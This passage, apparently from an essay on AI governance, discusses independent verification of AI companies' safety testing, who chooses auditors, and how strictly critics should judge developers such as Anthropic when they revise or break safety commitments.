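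The institute's experts found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had paid some of their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing had finished only after broad use inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in outside evaluators since the experts saw this evidence, so both may do better on this point in the next edition.

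Verification can be weak because the company usually chooses who verifies its commitments and decides what the verifier can see. A review may also cover so little that a company could pass it every year without reducing the risk. For example, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers checked whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures had made anything safer.

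Companies that allow outside checks also open themselves to criticism that their rivals avoid. METR could criticize Anthropic's Risk Report in detail because Anthropic had written one and let METR examine it. Journalists who report such findings should mention which other companies have allowed a similar review. Governments can prevent companies from choosing their own auditors by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fee, as long as there are enough auditors who understand the subject and have no ties to the industry.

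### How strict should critics be?

These rules don't settle how much a developer has to do wrong before people should condemn it. After Anthropic released Claude 3, people disputed whether the company had promised to stay behind the frontier, and they were soon arguing about what kind of criticism was fair.

Some participants wanted critics to concentrate on clear breaches of standards that most people accept. In their view, a long list of charges that mixes evidence with guesses spreads distrust without making clear which rule the company broke. Each side then builds up many small grievances until it stops listening to the other. They also said that company leaders handle many things at once, and even trustworthy people will get a few of them wrong. One of them conceded that asking critics to be this careful makes criticism harder, and that some people had trusted Anthropic too readily.

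Their opponents thought the stakes required a stricter standard than ordinary business ethics. Few people feel betrayed when a shop misses a target it announced, but in their view a company building something it believes might kill everyone owes the public firm promises. They thought readers should treat such a company's ambiguous statements as expressions of mood, not as plans. They also thought the company had a duty to explain itself however rudely people asked, and that widespread anger, if anything, gave it more reason to do so.

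The first group replied that Anthropic thinks delay could also lead to deaths. It argued that if the stakes are high enough that the company must justify everything it does, critics who want to slow it down should also be unusually careful about their accusations. This is a fair point about accusations, but a weak reason to excuse the company from explaining itself, because a mistaken critic can do far less damage than a mistaken developer.

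Criticising only clear breaches would protect the vaguest developers and leave the precise ones open to criticism, because companies write most of the standards themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause. A company with such a framework can hardly ever commit a clear breach.

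A stricter standard has the opposite problem if nobody writes it down. Developers cannot tell how to avoid condemnation, so criticism gives them little reason to behave better. SaferAI's results suggest that critics could ask each developer to match the strongest promise any rival has already made. This would be much more demanding than current practice, since the combined score of 51% is nearly three times the median. A developer would also find it hard to call a promise impossible when a competitor had already made it, although the competitor may not have kept it.

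Even strict critics disagree about what should happen after a company changes a promise. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse its retreat, and the index's panel argued that companies must honour a promise to pause whatever their competitors do. Habryka also wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable, but he thought the company was right to drop the policy.

High stakes are a good reason to expect more of developers, but they do not make weak evidence of dishonesty any stronger. Critics can argue from the danger alone that Anthropic's models need better protection against state-backed thieves, whether or not the company ever promised it. But if they say Anthropic lied about that protection, they should be able to cite the promise and its date, and show what the company did instead.
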